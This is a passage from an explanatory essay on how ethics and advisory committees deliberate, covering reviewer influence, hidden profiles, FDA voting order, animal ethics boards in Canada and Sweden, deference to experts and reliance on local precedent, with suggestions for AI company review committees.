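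Sometimes another organisation had done the earlier work. One reviewer told the researchers that when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had backed a study, the board's physicians mostly accepted the science because "a lot of really good minds" had already looked at it. Relying on NIH backing is a sensible way to save effort on scientific merit, but it is weaker evidence that participants are selected fairly, because NIH reviewers score a study mainly on its importance, methods, originality, researchers and setting.

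Private agreement is the hardest explanation to test. Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were, and boards may well have reached the right decision in many of the cases where they skipped a criterion. But when members don't discuss the risks, neither the chair nor someone listening to a recording can tell whether they each found the risks acceptable or didn't think about them. Asking members to write down their views before the meeting would at least separate the two cases.

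### How an opening summary sets the agenda

Relying on a primary reviewer helps explain who speaks and what goes unmentioned. The reviewer's opening summary can unintentionally narrow the discussion.

1. The office picks the primary reviewer, and sometimes a second one, usually for their expertise. At Mid Michigan College, the other members review only summary information unless they ask for the full file.
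2. The primary reviewer describes the study and lists some concerns. In one recorded example, the reviewer of a study of heart scans said that the application was too brief and asked which tests patients would have before the scan.
3. The chair asks the second reviewer and then the other members for comments. It is easiest to comment on a concern that the reviewer has just explained. To raise a new one, a member must have noticed it alone, must believe that the reviewer was wrong to leave it out, and must be willing to prolong the meeting.
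4. The chair turns the concerns that came up into a list of requested changes, and the board votes on that list. A criterion missing from the opening summary can easily be missing from the vote.

A reviewer who also gives a verdict at the start may influence the others further. WCG's *The Science of Meetings* (2022), a guide from a company that runs commercial ethics boards, warns that a forceful first speaker can win over members who had planned to vote the other way, and that some of them tell the chair about their doubts only afterwards. This warning is a practitioner's account rather than a measured finding. British ethics board members also described lead reviewers and chairs as influential in *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*.

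Boards can keep the primary reviewer but change what that person does. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *IRB Meetings* requires the reviewer's summary to be brief because the other members should already have read the application. Under Virginia Tech's *IRB Meeting Conduct*, primary reviewers lead the members through the legal criteria for approval. A reviewer who follows that procedure covers every criterion, including any that seem uninteresting.

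### Facts that only one member knows

Even when members are willing to contribute, groups tend to discuss information that everyone already has. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. In some groups, each student read only part of the information, divided so that the best candidate looked worse than a rival. These students could have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but they mostly chose the one who had looked best at the start. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because members can see the best choice only by combining their separate facts.

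Suppose that three people must decide whether to approve a drug trial. There are two good reasons to approve it, and all three members know both from the opening summary. There are also three reasons to refuse, each as weighty as a reason to approve:

- The cardiologist knows that the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm.
- The pharmacist knows that it reacts badly with a common antidepressant.
- The unaffiliated member knows that the local clinic cannot provide the promised check-ups.

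Every member knows the same two reasons to approve but only one reason to refuse, so each arrives in favour. Together, they know three reasons to refuse. If they begin by saying which way they lean, they will find that they all agree and may stop there.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose each member mentions any given fact half the time. A fact that all three know will come up unless all three leave it out, so the chance that it comes up is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. A fact that only one member knows has a 50 per cent chance, and the chance that all three objections come up is 0.5³, or about 13 per cent. Adding members who know only the shared facts would make those facts almost certain to come up, but the objections would be no more likely to be raised.

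People also have reasons to keep unusual knowledge to themselves. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA committees, points out that specialised knowledge takes effort to explain and that people may hold back new ideas for fear that others will think badly of them.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

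These experiments show what happens when the unshared facts favour a different decision from the shared ones, but not how often that occurs on a real committee. Unlike the students, ethics board members can usually consult the whole file. They are probably most likely to overlook knowledge that isn't in the file, such as a pharmacist's memory of a similar drug or a security engineer's knowledge of how attackers work.

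### Four panels and the same grant applications

Discussion might still be worthwhile if it led different committees towards the same answer. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, tested this by dividing 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four mock panels. They gave the panels a pool of 25 real applications for cancer research grants, with the applicants' names disguised. On each panel that received an application, three members read it closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and the members scored those again.

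Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa and falls below 0 when agreement is worse than chance.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel (average) | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Before discussion, only those later discussed | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
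| After discussion, the whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Within panels, discussion raised agreement among the assigned reviewers, measured by alpha, from almost nothing to 0.553. Between panels, alpha fell from 0.231 to 0.095, and Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion made the panels disagree more. The fall is weak evidence for that, because the first figure covers all the applications and the second only those that a panel discussed. For the discussed applications alone, alpha between panels was close to zero both before and after discussion. In a separate comparison of 12 applications, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which suggests divergence but is of borderline statistical significance. The safest conclusion is that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

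For example, two panels each gave the same application an average score of 3.0 before they met. On one panel, all three reviewers were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a study with such serious problems. One reviewer switched to 5, and the other two immediately followed. The other panel's average was still 3.0 after its meeting.

Pier and colleagues counted 15 such challenges to another member's score. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (correlation 0.98), but there were only four panels, and the correlation can't show that the challenges caused the changes. NIH rules may add to the convergence. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and other members can score privately within that range but are expected to say so if they want to score outside it.

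The reviewers knew that no money depended on their scores, although most of those who answered a survey rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones. Pier and colleagues also cite an earlier Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. Neither result proves that discussion is useless, because a panel may have moved away from the others' decisions by finding a real flaw that they missed. But when members of a committee come to agree, the chair learns little about whether another committee would have reached the same answer.

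### Voting in turn and voting at once

The FDA's advisory committees are panels of outside experts who answer yes-or-no questions about new drugs and devices. The agency can ignore their advice, much as a company's leadership can ignore a review committee. Until 2007, members voted aloud in seating order. In 1999 the first member to vote on the painkiller Vioxx said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one". Since 2007, members have voted electronically at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. The change gave researchers a chance to see how far members follow one another.

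In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs. Members were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when they voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. That difference alone does not prove that members copied each other, since the later questions, which were decided by simultaneous vote, might have been harder. The researchers built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also consider earlier votes, and used the exact order of the votes to help distinguish the two groups.

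A simplified version shows why a sensible person might follow the others. Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's private assessment is right about 80 per cent of the time, and that members want to be about 58 per cent sure before they vote yes. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and the first two members vote yes. Each of those votes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The third member privately thinks the answer is no, which divides the odds by 4:

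odds of yes = 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1

The third member is 80 per cent sure of yes and votes that way. This vote would have been yes whatever the member privately thought, so it adds no new information. If the fourth member privately thinks no but treats all three votes as independent, they will put the odds of yes at 16 to 1. The committee may end up unanimous based on only two people's opinions.

Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment to follow earlier votes, and that about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn differed from what the member would otherwise have chosen. The second figure is lower because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too evenly split to change it. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones (55 per cent compared with 38). A committee that replaces its members often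 may therefore have more people who follow the first speaker, at least until the newcomers gain experience.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It covers 563 FDA committee meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, in which unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent of questions. After the voting method changed, discussions covered more varied topics, members put more of their questions to each other, and they shared the speaking time more equally. Once the researchers allowed for the breadth of discussion, the remaining effect of the voting method was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. They suggest that members who must vote before hearing the others' votes have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know.

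Both explanations could be true, since the same member might ask fewer questions and then follow the first few votes. If the problem is only that members copy votes, voting simultaneously will correct about one vote in eleven. If it also changes how members prepare and question each other, the benefit could be larger, particularly for the unshared facts in a hidden profile.

The same study also has rare evidence about whether committees made the right decisions. After the change, a smaller share of the drugs they recommended later left the market or received the FDA's most serious safety warning. Committees also recommended slightly more drugs than before, so greater caution does not explain the improvement. Something else that changed around 2007 might explain it, because the study compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen sets of committees. The study also counts only drugs that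 committees should have rejected or recommended with stricter limits, not good drugs that they turned down.

### What a company committee could change

Before a meeting, a review committee at an AI company could ask every member to write down a verdict, the main reasons for it and any missing information. The chair would then reveal all the answers at once and start the discussion with points that only one member had raised. This procedure would deal most directly with hidden profiles.

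Written judgments alone do not stop members from shifting towards each other in a meeting. Pier's reviewers did so even though they had scored their applications and written detailed critiques in advance. The committee should keep the original answers and compare them with the final ones, so that someone can ask why when several members change their minds quickly. Pier and colleagues also suggest having every panel score a few standard applications as a benchmark. A company could use past models for this.

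The opening presentation needs similar care, especially if the team that built the model writes the reports the committee reads. A member from outside that team could present the case, and the chair could keep a list of the questions company policy requires the committee to answer. Lidz recommends such a checklist for ethics boards, but he saw that some boards with a checklist for vulnerable groups still never discussed why a study excluded those groups. The chair should therefore ask for a reason under each heading instead of accepting a tick.

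Members should cast their final votes simultaneously and explain them afterwards. Of the three changes, this one has the best evidence from real committees, and it takes almost no effort. *Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process* argues that boards weaken the protection of participants when they settle conflicts by voting, and that they should mediate between members instead. Mediation may well produce a better plan than a narrow majority would. But seeking consensus also puts pressure on the last dissenter, and if that person gives in, the outcome looks the same as real agreement. A committee could mediate after voting, when everyone knows how much disagreement there is to resolve.

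Recording dissent has less direct evidence behind it. The FDA's members explain their votes in public, so the benefits of the 2007 change may depend partly on that openness. Inside a company, members might write more cautiously if they expected a court or a journalist to read their objections. Still, an advisory committee has a particular reason to record dissent, because a chief executive who is told only "approve" cannot know whether the vote was nine to nothing or five to four, or whether the one member who understands cyberattacks voted against.

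## Scientists and lay members on Canadian animal ethics committees: expertise and deference

Members who say little at a meeting may be deferring to someone who knows more. A recording cannot confirm this, but interviews can at least reveal what the quiet members thought they were doing. For *Factors influencing the effectiveness of research ethics committees* (Schuppli and Fraser, 2007), Catherine Schuppli interviewed 28 members of the animal research ethics boards at four universities in western Canada. Thirteen were scientists with experience of animal research, and six were community members, the lay people from outside the university whom Canadian policy requires boards to include. The rest were veterinarians, animal technicians and academics who did not use animals.

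Schuppli sat on one of the four boards as its student member, and 13 of the interviewees were her fellow members, who may have spoken more frankly to someone they knew. But she found her interviewees through each university's director of animal care, who may have steered her away from the unhappiest members.

### How the Canadian boards chose their members

Each board had between 7 and 17 voting members, including three to ten scientists but only one or two community members. This imbalance came partly from a tradition that every department using animals should send a representative. Departments had nominated nine of the 13 scientists, and some saw it as their job to defend their departments. One wanted to "feel that someone is in there fighting for your corner". Three scientists had joined after frustrating experiences as applicants, to find out how the board worked or to make sure it didn't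 go too far. Two technicians had joined because they thought the board was too lenient.

Four of the six community members were friends, relatives or neighbours of board members or animal-care staff. They were formally unaffiliated, but criticising the university meant criticising the workplace of someone they knew. The other two came through a local animal protection organisation. One of them opposed all use of animals in research, yet colleagues described him as active and well respected, and he said he did not obstruct the board's efforts to reach consensus. This is only one case, but it gives universities little reason to choose friends of staff over critics of animal research.

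Most of the interviewees found the meetings comfortable and respectful. Three of the six community members had found them intimidating at first, although they did not think the scientists intended this, and the feeling faded for two of them. Much of the discussion was too technical for them to join. *Decisions about the Use of Animals in Research* (Schuppli, 2011), a later paper on the same interviews, describes a community member who watched the others' body language to tell whether something in an application should worry her. A member who relies on such cues will seldom notice a problem that the scientists have missed.

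Members had served for 6.5 years on average, and one had served for 22 years at a university with a nominal four-year limit. Time on the board had mixed effects. One community member felt she had to leave after six years to keep a "lay" perspective. But if new members are too nervous to object at first, a short fixed term could remove them just as they become confident enough to do so.

Schuppli and Fraser did not compare the decisions of boards with different memberships, so their interviews can explain how all this might have tilted decisions towards scientific interests, but not how far it did. The boards decided by consensus, which can give a lone dissenter more power than a vote would. One scientist remembered a board rejecting an application because the board's only community member disagreed, while a community member elsewhere doubted that her single opinion would count. Rejections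 were rare. One university's board rejected no applications and two others rejected 0.6 and 3 per cent, though the first board attached conditions to 80 per cent of the applications it reviewed.

### Equal numbers in Sweden

If community members lack influence because they are outnumbered, they should have more influence in Sweden. Since 1989, Swedish boards have had a lawyer as chair and equal numbers of scientific and lay members, now six of each. Political parties choose most of the lay members, and animal welfare or animal rights organisations choose one or two.

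*Bringing in the controversy* (Poort, Holmberg and Ideland, 2013) reports that the scientists still prevailed, based on observation of 12 meetings and interviews with 20 members. The lay members from political parties tended to keep quiet for fear of seeming stupid. The animal rights representatives had mostly stopped arguing about rights, which could get them dismissed as fanatics, and instead cited scientific papers on how to reduce suffering. Discussion was almost entirely about technical improvements to the experiments. The boards approved 99 per cent of applications, some with changes.

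A later survey suggests the difference in influence persisted. In *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* (Tjärnström, Weber and colleagues, 2018), 74 Swedish members rated four statements about their meetings, such as "I am being listened to", from 1 to 5. The median total was 19 out of 20 for researchers and 11 for lay members from animal organisations. About 82 per cent of the researchers thought the committees considered every relevant ethical aspect, compared with 25 per cent of those lay members. Fewer than half the people invited took part, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. Members who oppose most animal research may also feel ignored when others have listened to them but disagreed.

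Having equal numbers of scientists and lay members also balanced the committees less than it seemed to, because the lay members were not a single bloc. Those from political parties felt most empathy for patients who might benefit from the research, while those from animal organisations felt most for the animals. In a dispute over whether a cure justifies an animal's pain, most of the other lay members might side with the scientists against those from animal organisations.

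| Country | Experts | Lay or animal-protection members | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (four universities) | 3 to 10 scientists, plus veterinarians and technicians on most boards | 1 or 2 community members | Some community members felt outnumbered or intimidated |
| Sweden | 6 | 6, including 1 or 2 from animal organisations | Party representatives kept quiet; discussion was mostly technical |
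| Germany | Up to two thirds of the board | One third, from animal protection groups | Most of the animal protection members thought boards sided too much with the institution |
| Netherlands (animal biotechnology only) | 9 | None | Unanimous in 90% of cases; discussion was mostly technical |

The Dutch board also concentrated on technical matters, although it had no lay members whom scientists might intimidate. Poort and colleagues suggest another reason for this focus in the Swedish case. Members who disagreed about whether an experiment was worth the suffering could still agree on a better painkiller, so a board looking for consensus kept returning to such questions. A Swiss board of experts had more room for general debate, partly because it could choose controversial applications instead of advising on every one.

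Critics see the technical focus as a failure. In *Normative Dilemmas in Sweden's Ethical Review Policy for Animal Experiments*, Svärd (2017) cites with approval the philosopher Birgitta Forsman's 1992 argument that minor details had pushed out the large ethical questions. But technical comments can also protect animals. Varga describes a study of Swedish minutes from 1989 to 2000, in which 18.1 per cent of applications were approved only after changes, most of them meant to reduce suffering. In a Canadian study that Varga also reviews, most comments at meetings were technical, but some of these affected how researchers would treat the animals.

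The boards seem to have been much better at improving experiments than at asking whether they should take place. In *Reviewing the Review*, Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues (2021) examined 18 Swedish applications and the decisions on them. Most of the decisions did not include the weighing of harm against benefit that the law requires. Members may have weighed them aloud without recording it, so the documents alone cannot show whether they did. Researchers at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences plan to attend meetings as part of the university's project *Transparency and solid decisions*, which runs until December 2027.

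### Two kinds of deference

Lay members have to accept some claims that they cannot check. Whether this is reasonable depends on the kind of claim.

Suppose a researcher wants to perform 90-minute operations on rats, and the board's veterinarian warns that the proposed anaesthetic will wear off after an hour. A community member who knows nothing about anaesthetics accepts this and votes to require a different drug. Veterinarians and technicians on the Canadian boards noticed unsuitable anaesthetics like this. The member has deferred, but the question has a right answer, the veterinarian is trained to know it, and another veterinarian could correct a mistake. A member who insisted on forming an independent opinion about the anaesthetic would only make the board worse.

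In the second kind of deference, members accept a value judgment because a specialist made it. Most of the Canadian applications had already passed peer review, in which other scientists assess a study for the agency that funds it. According to Schuppli, 23 of the 28 members seemed to treat this approval as proof that the research was valuable to society and justified, as well as scientifically sound. One scientist said that if a peer-reviewed grant supported a study, he did not worry much about its purpose. Nine members said they weighed harms against benefits but accepted the agency's approval as a substitute.

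The funding agency's reviewers had judged whether an experiment was likely to add to knowledge. The board had to decide whether that knowledge was worth the animals' pain, and expertise in kidney disease, for example, gives a scientist no special authority on that question. One community member doubted that funding agencies considered that question, and said that if the board didn't either, "then nobody is going to". Schuppli warns that her counts come from open-ended conversations and reflect what members said about their decisions, which may differ from what they did.

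Specialists can still help with a value judgment by supplying facts. A technician who has watched animals recover from an operation knows more than a lay member about how much they suffer. The technician can describe the suffering, and the whole committee can then decide whether the research justifies it.

In practice, specialists often combine the two kinds of claim. A researcher may say that a study "needs" 128 mice. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is:

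mice in each group = 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference between the groups that the study should be able to detect, measured in standard deviations. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. Each group needs 64 mice (128 in total) if *d* is 0.5, and 16 mice (32 in total) if *d* is 1. A statistician should check the arithmetic. Someone also has to decide whether detecting the smaller difference is worth another 96 mice, and a board that accepts 128 as a technical requirement makes that decision without discussing it.

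### The case for more experts

Scientists have a good argument for keeping their majority. Lay members may not recognise a badly designed experiment, which harms animals and teaches nobody anything. One Canadian community member skipped the section on procedures because she did not think she understood it well enough. Another spent about four minutes on each application, mainly checking how the researcher had filled in the form.

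*How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 studies. In one, which used meeting transcripts from ten American boards, scientists were more likely than other members to discuss the choice of species, the number of animals and the research team's skills. Other studies raised concerns that boards lacked expertise in statistics and ethics.

Too little expertise can also make a board less independent. A 1998 Swedish government report concluded that the boards could not judge for themselves whether researchers could use an alternative to animals. They had to rely on what the applicants told them. Replacing scientists with lay members would have increased this dependence.

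But lay members do catch some faults. One Canadian community member looked for forms on which researchers had put the expected rate of illness at zero when it could not be. A careful reader can also notice that a justification is missing without knowing how to write one. In *Approved Ambiguities*, Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) analysed 44 Swedish applications from 2020 and found that they often contained too little information about harm, benefit or alternatives to animals.

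Lay members also ask questions that specialists may be embarrassed to ask. A Canadian academic who did not use animals valued community members for their "obvious" and "unsophisticated" questions. Everyone interviewed from one board thought one community member had strongly influenced its discussions. These accounts, like the recorded American meetings, suggest lay members can contribute, but nobody has compared the mistakes of boards with and without them.

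Animal technicians, who were neither lay members nor scientists, provided some of the most useful knowledge. Eight of Schuppli's interviewees thought them especially important because they know how researchers treat animals in practice as well as what the researchers promise in the application. The technicians were also less inclined than other members to trust the researchers. But one technician felt that her board discounted her opinion and was not sure it passed her concerns on to the scientists. Technicians may also work for the scientists they are judging.

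This evidence supports having enough scientists to find technical faults, but not letting them decide alone what the results are worth. Schuppli and Fraser recommend more community members, partly because people find it easier to dissent when somebody agrees with them. They also suggest advertising for members and interviewing them, as boards in Australia and New Zealand do. The Swedish experience suggests that extra seats will not be enough. A participant in the expert forum described in *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* similarly said that diverse views matter more than greater numbers.

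### Judging a colleague's evaluation

This problem is worse at an AI company. Suppose the company tests whether a new model can break into a computer network. Only a few people can tell whether the test was hard enough, or whether the model would have done better with different tools. Many of them are likely to work with the team that ran the test, and some may have helped design it. Milford and colleagues cite interviews in which members of American boards said they checked research less closely when they trusted the applicants' expertise. In a separate survey, however, board members claimed that applicants' credentials did not affect the quality of review.

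A company cannot simply exclude these colleagues, because its committee might then miss a weak test, but it can ask them to answer the factual questions separately. Suppose the model fails in all 300 attempts to break into the network. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a standard approximation gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent, on its success rate, with 95 per cent confidence. A specialist can explain this and say whether the attempts resembled a real attack. Whether a 1 per cent success rate is acceptable in a model that millions of people will use depends on how much harm an attack could do and how much risk the company should impose on others. Cybersecurity experts can help estimate the harm, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

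The specialists could therefore write down their factual findings, and the main reasons they might be wrong, before anyone discusses release. A member from another field could then open the discussion of whether the risk is acceptable. The committee should also hear directly from the engineers who ran the test, preferably without their managers in the room. Like the animal technicians, they may know about problems that are missing from the written report.

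Employees from other departments would only partly solve the problem. A company lawyer may be a lay member on cyberattacks, but is still affiliated with the company and has a financial tie to it. Outside specialists can check the facts with less at stake, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for their opinions. The company still needs people with some independence to judge what risk is acceptable.

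### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried a mixed panel on AI research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals for grants from a large AI programme at the university. Applicants had to describe the risks their research posed to society and how they would reduce them. The panel, made up of academics from several disciplines, read these statements and could ask for changes. Researchers received their money only after completing the process.

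The panel considered the long-range effects of research, which American ethics boards leave out. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, harmful uses of the results, and unrepresentative data.

In a survey, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The 58 per cent figure has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 37 to 77 per cent, which implies only about 26 respondents. The researchers were judging the effect on their own work, and the people who evaluated the review had helped to create it. The researchers' willingness to repeat the review could mean that it was useful or that it required little effort.

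The survey cannot show that the projects became safer or that the mix of disciplines made any difference, because no panel of computer scientists reviewed the same proposals. The panelists were all academic experts from Stanford, so the survey also cannot show what lay or unaffiliated members would add.

A company may find the Stanford panel's timing easier to copy than its membership. The panel saw proposals before the work had funding, when researchers could still easily change the design. A committee that first sees a model shortly before release has fewer options.

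## Three boards observed by Laura Stark: how past decisions become precedent

Committees defer to their own past decisions as well as to experts. The sociologist Laura Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), followed three American ethics boards for a year and found that members usually settled hard cases by comparing them with studies they had already decided, rather than by working through the Common Rule. Stark calls these past cases local precedents. They help explain why researchers who know a board well can predict its decisions, and why a board in the next city can treat the same study differently.

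### A year with three boards

Stark attended the boards' full meetings and recorded most of them. She also interviewed most of the members and a national sample of chairs. She told Inside Higher Ed that six other boards had turned her down, and that she got access only by going back to chairs who had seemed especially keen on such research. More guarded boards may behave differently.

The three boards had no contact with each other but reached decisions in similar ways. In *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (Rubenstein, 2012), Stark attributed this to the federal rules, which give every board a similar mix of specialists who have to persuade one another. She also said that boards approve about 95 per cent of studies with changes and rarely approve or refuse one outright. A precedent therefore usually affected what a board asked a researcher to change, and much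 less often whether the research could go ahead.

Board members often arrived with serious disagreements, but their votes were almost always unanimous. *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) describes three ways in which members justified their views to each other. They could cite a fact, such as similar failure rates reported in a recent article. They could draw on personal experience, for example by saying that their father would not understand the consent form. They could also draw on professional experience, for example by saying that people in their own studies had reacted differently. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive.

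Brian Hunt, a biomedical researcher who chairs the ethics board at Wheaton College, thinks Stark generalizes too much about boards. In *Behind Closed Doors, Part 2*, he argues that members naturally carry more weight on studies in their own field, and that he relies on psychologists and political scientists when a study uses methods he doesn't know. That is a fair defence of deferring to experts on the study under review. But boards also reuse the remedies that experts persuaded them to adopt, so an expert's opinion of one study can determine what the board requires of another that the expert has never read.

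### How an exception becomes a rule

In an earlier article, Stark describes a decision that could easily have become a precedent. A researcher needed to stretch the letter of the rules to recruit the right participants. A psychologist on the board urged his colleagues to "let her do it", partly because of the discussion they had just had and partly because he knew she was very conscientious. The members understood that others might read the rules differently. The chair accepted that if there was a problem, the board would have to admit its mistake to the government and get its "hand slapped".

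The board may well have been right. But suppose that it later receives other applications that look similar. The exception could become a rule in four steps:

1. **A first hard case.** The regulations don't settle the question, so the members argue it out and approve this researcher's plan.
2. **A remembered solution.** Members leave with a short version of what happened, which is that the board allowed this way of recruiting.
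3. **Reuse.** A year later, a researcher whom nobody on the board knows proposes the same method. Someone recalls the earlier approval, and the board agrees in a few minutes to something that once took a long discussion.
4. **Loss of the reasons.** The first approval depended on a researcher whom a member trusted. By the fourth approval, the board has a run of cases that all point the same way, and nobody thinks to ask what the first one depended on.

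Official records make the last step more likely. Stark found that a board's documents present it as a single actor. She argues, and Hunt repeats, that this frees members to propose things they would not have suggested under their own names. The documents also tend to leave out who vouched for whom.

A simple model shows how this process can make each board consistent without bringing different boards closer to agreement. Suppose that a new kind of study could get either condition A or condition B, and that each board picks one at random the first time and repeats that choice 90 per cent of the time afterwards. Two boards' second decisions will still match only 50 per cent of the time, as their first decisions did. If A is the right answer, about half the boards will usually choose B, and their records will be as consistent as those of the boards that usually choose A.

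Stark found this kind of divergence when she presented 18 boards with a hypothetical study of whether companies screened out former convicts differently depending on race. It resembled real work by the sociologist Devah Pager, who sent testers to apply for jobs, some of them with invented criminal records. The employers in such a study cannot give consent, because the test fails if they know about it. According to Inside Higher Ed, the boards responded very differently. Stark attributes this to their histories, and Pager came to the same view after dealing with several boards. Two boards could reasonably raise different concerns without either misreading the rules. One that remembers an angry local business might concentrate on the employers, while one that remembers an assault on a student doing fieldwork might ask about the testers' safety.

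The National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, summarising a talk by Stark, reports that earlier surveys attributed such differences to uneven staffing, time and training. Stark regards precedent as a second cause, and both could operate together. Her evidence that each board is consistent over time is weaker than her evidence that boards differ from each other, because she watched meetings rather than giving a board the same case twice. Andrew Hedrick, who analyses applications for Ohio State University's boards, told Relias Media that a board may accept a consent form one week and a different member may call similar wording too thin the next. Researchers are often the first to notice, and the inconsistency annoys them. Precedent can make a board consistent only when someone in the room remembers the earlier case.

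### When the members who remember leave

Most boards rely on members to remember their precedents, so rotation determines how long the precedents last. According to the National Academies, Stark believes that boards with low turnover develop inertia and look for an increasingly narrow set of problems, while boards with high turnover are likely to decide similar cases differently over time. Some of the boards she studied had adopted term limits because research methods change, and so do the people best suited to judge them.

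When a member leaves, the board may forget a past case altogether and have to think it through again, which takes time but gives it a chance to correct a mistake. It is more dangerous if the remaining members remember the outcome but not the reasons, because they cannot tell when the precedent has stopped applying. Hedrick's example shows how small the relevant difference between cases can be. A board might reasonably treat an online survey of hospital patients as anonymous if it asks only for age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. If the next survey also asks for a postcode, some patients may be identifiable. A member who remembers only that "we treat those surveys as anonymous" will get the second case wrong.

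Writing things down helps only if the document reaches the meeting. Rena Lederman, an anthropologist who served on Princeton's board, wrote a memo for her colleagues about ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among the people they study. She told Relias Media, in *Ethnography proposals pose problems for IRBs*, that the memo had no lasting effect and that she had to explain the method again more or less every time. Ryan, Cooper and Drey (2013), three members of a university committee in London, report in *University Research Ethics Committees as learning communities* that their colleagues often cited past decisions but rarely wrote down what they had learned. The three recommend training in which members decide example cases together and discuss the values behind their answers.

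### Searchable records of decisions

Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, built what it called a decision bank. In *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making*, Bean, Henry and colleagues (2010) describe an archive sorted by issue, such as consent, study design and privacy, so that a board member can look up how the hospital handled the same problem in otherwise different studies. Only people at the hospital can use it, but the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public archive.

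*Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful attempt to work out what such a record should contain. The team, which included Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania, wanted summaries that were comprehensive, valid, searchable and efficient to produce. They started with comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments that doctors already use, as the English transfusion trial did. They tried several ways of summarising boards' past decisions, but none met all four criteria.

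The criteria conflict, because a summary that includes every issue takes longer to write, and a quick one may omit detail that a later board needs. Old files are also harder to summarize, because someone who was not at the meeting has to reconstruct the reasons from whatever the board wrote down. Fernandez Lynch told Relias Media that the team had concluded boards should write the summaries while they review a study, and planned to test this next. A busy hospital board may struggle to find the time, but an AI company's review committee makes few enough major decisions to write up every one.

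Software may reduce the effort. *Managing What You Can't Measure* suggests sorting past studies by features such as treatment, disease and risk level, so that a board can see comparable cases. Large language models could go further because they can search ordinary prose, including unsorted minutes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed this in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (2025). They would train a model on the ethics literature and an institution's own files, give it access to current documents, and use it to screen applications, check new decisions against old ones and support members' judgment. People would still make the important decisions. This is only a proposal, and the paper calls for pilot studies to test it.

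Such a system would find old cases more easily than it would recover missing reasons. If the minutes record only that the board approved a recruitment method, a model asked to explain the approval may produce a plausible reason that no member gave. Fast retrieval could also speed up the third step of the mechanism by supplying ten approvals of superficially similar cases. A committee could ask the system to look for past decisions that went the other way and for facts that distinguish the new case from the old ones. An added difficulty for an AI company is that the model doing the search might be closely related to the model under review.

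### Which past decisions should count

Some people who work in ethics review think boards should avoid precedent. Gary Allen, who wrote a research ethics manual for Griffith University in Australia, calls it a trap in AHRECS's *The seductive peril of precedent-based decision making*. He understands why it appeals to busy committees that want to be quick and fair. But he argues that a board should decide each project on its own details, that applicants cannot answer precedents they have never seen, and that boards which follow precedent tend to become too cautious. He would rather committees write guidance that connects common problems to general principles, and add to it when a researcher finds a good new solution.

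Harvard Medical School's *Ethics Outside the Box* responds to the worry about rigidity by saying that a board can depart from a precedent if it explains why in the decision. It also suggests that boards could remove sensitive details before publishing decisions, or wait until a study is over. This is closer to Allen's position than it appears, because Allen mainly objects to asking "what did we do last time?" and stopping there, which published reasons make harder to do. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* also recommends summaries of decided cases, to keep old and new members consistent, and cites the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which uses this approach for medical records in England and Wales.

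Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts rather than AI models, goes further by having a written rule on precedent. Under its charter, earlier decisions have precedential value, and the board is to treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. Such a precedent does not bind the board as a higher court's ruling binds a lower court, but a panel that wants to depart from it has a specific decision to argue against. Because the rule refers to the applicable policies, a precedent loses force when Meta changes the policy behind it.

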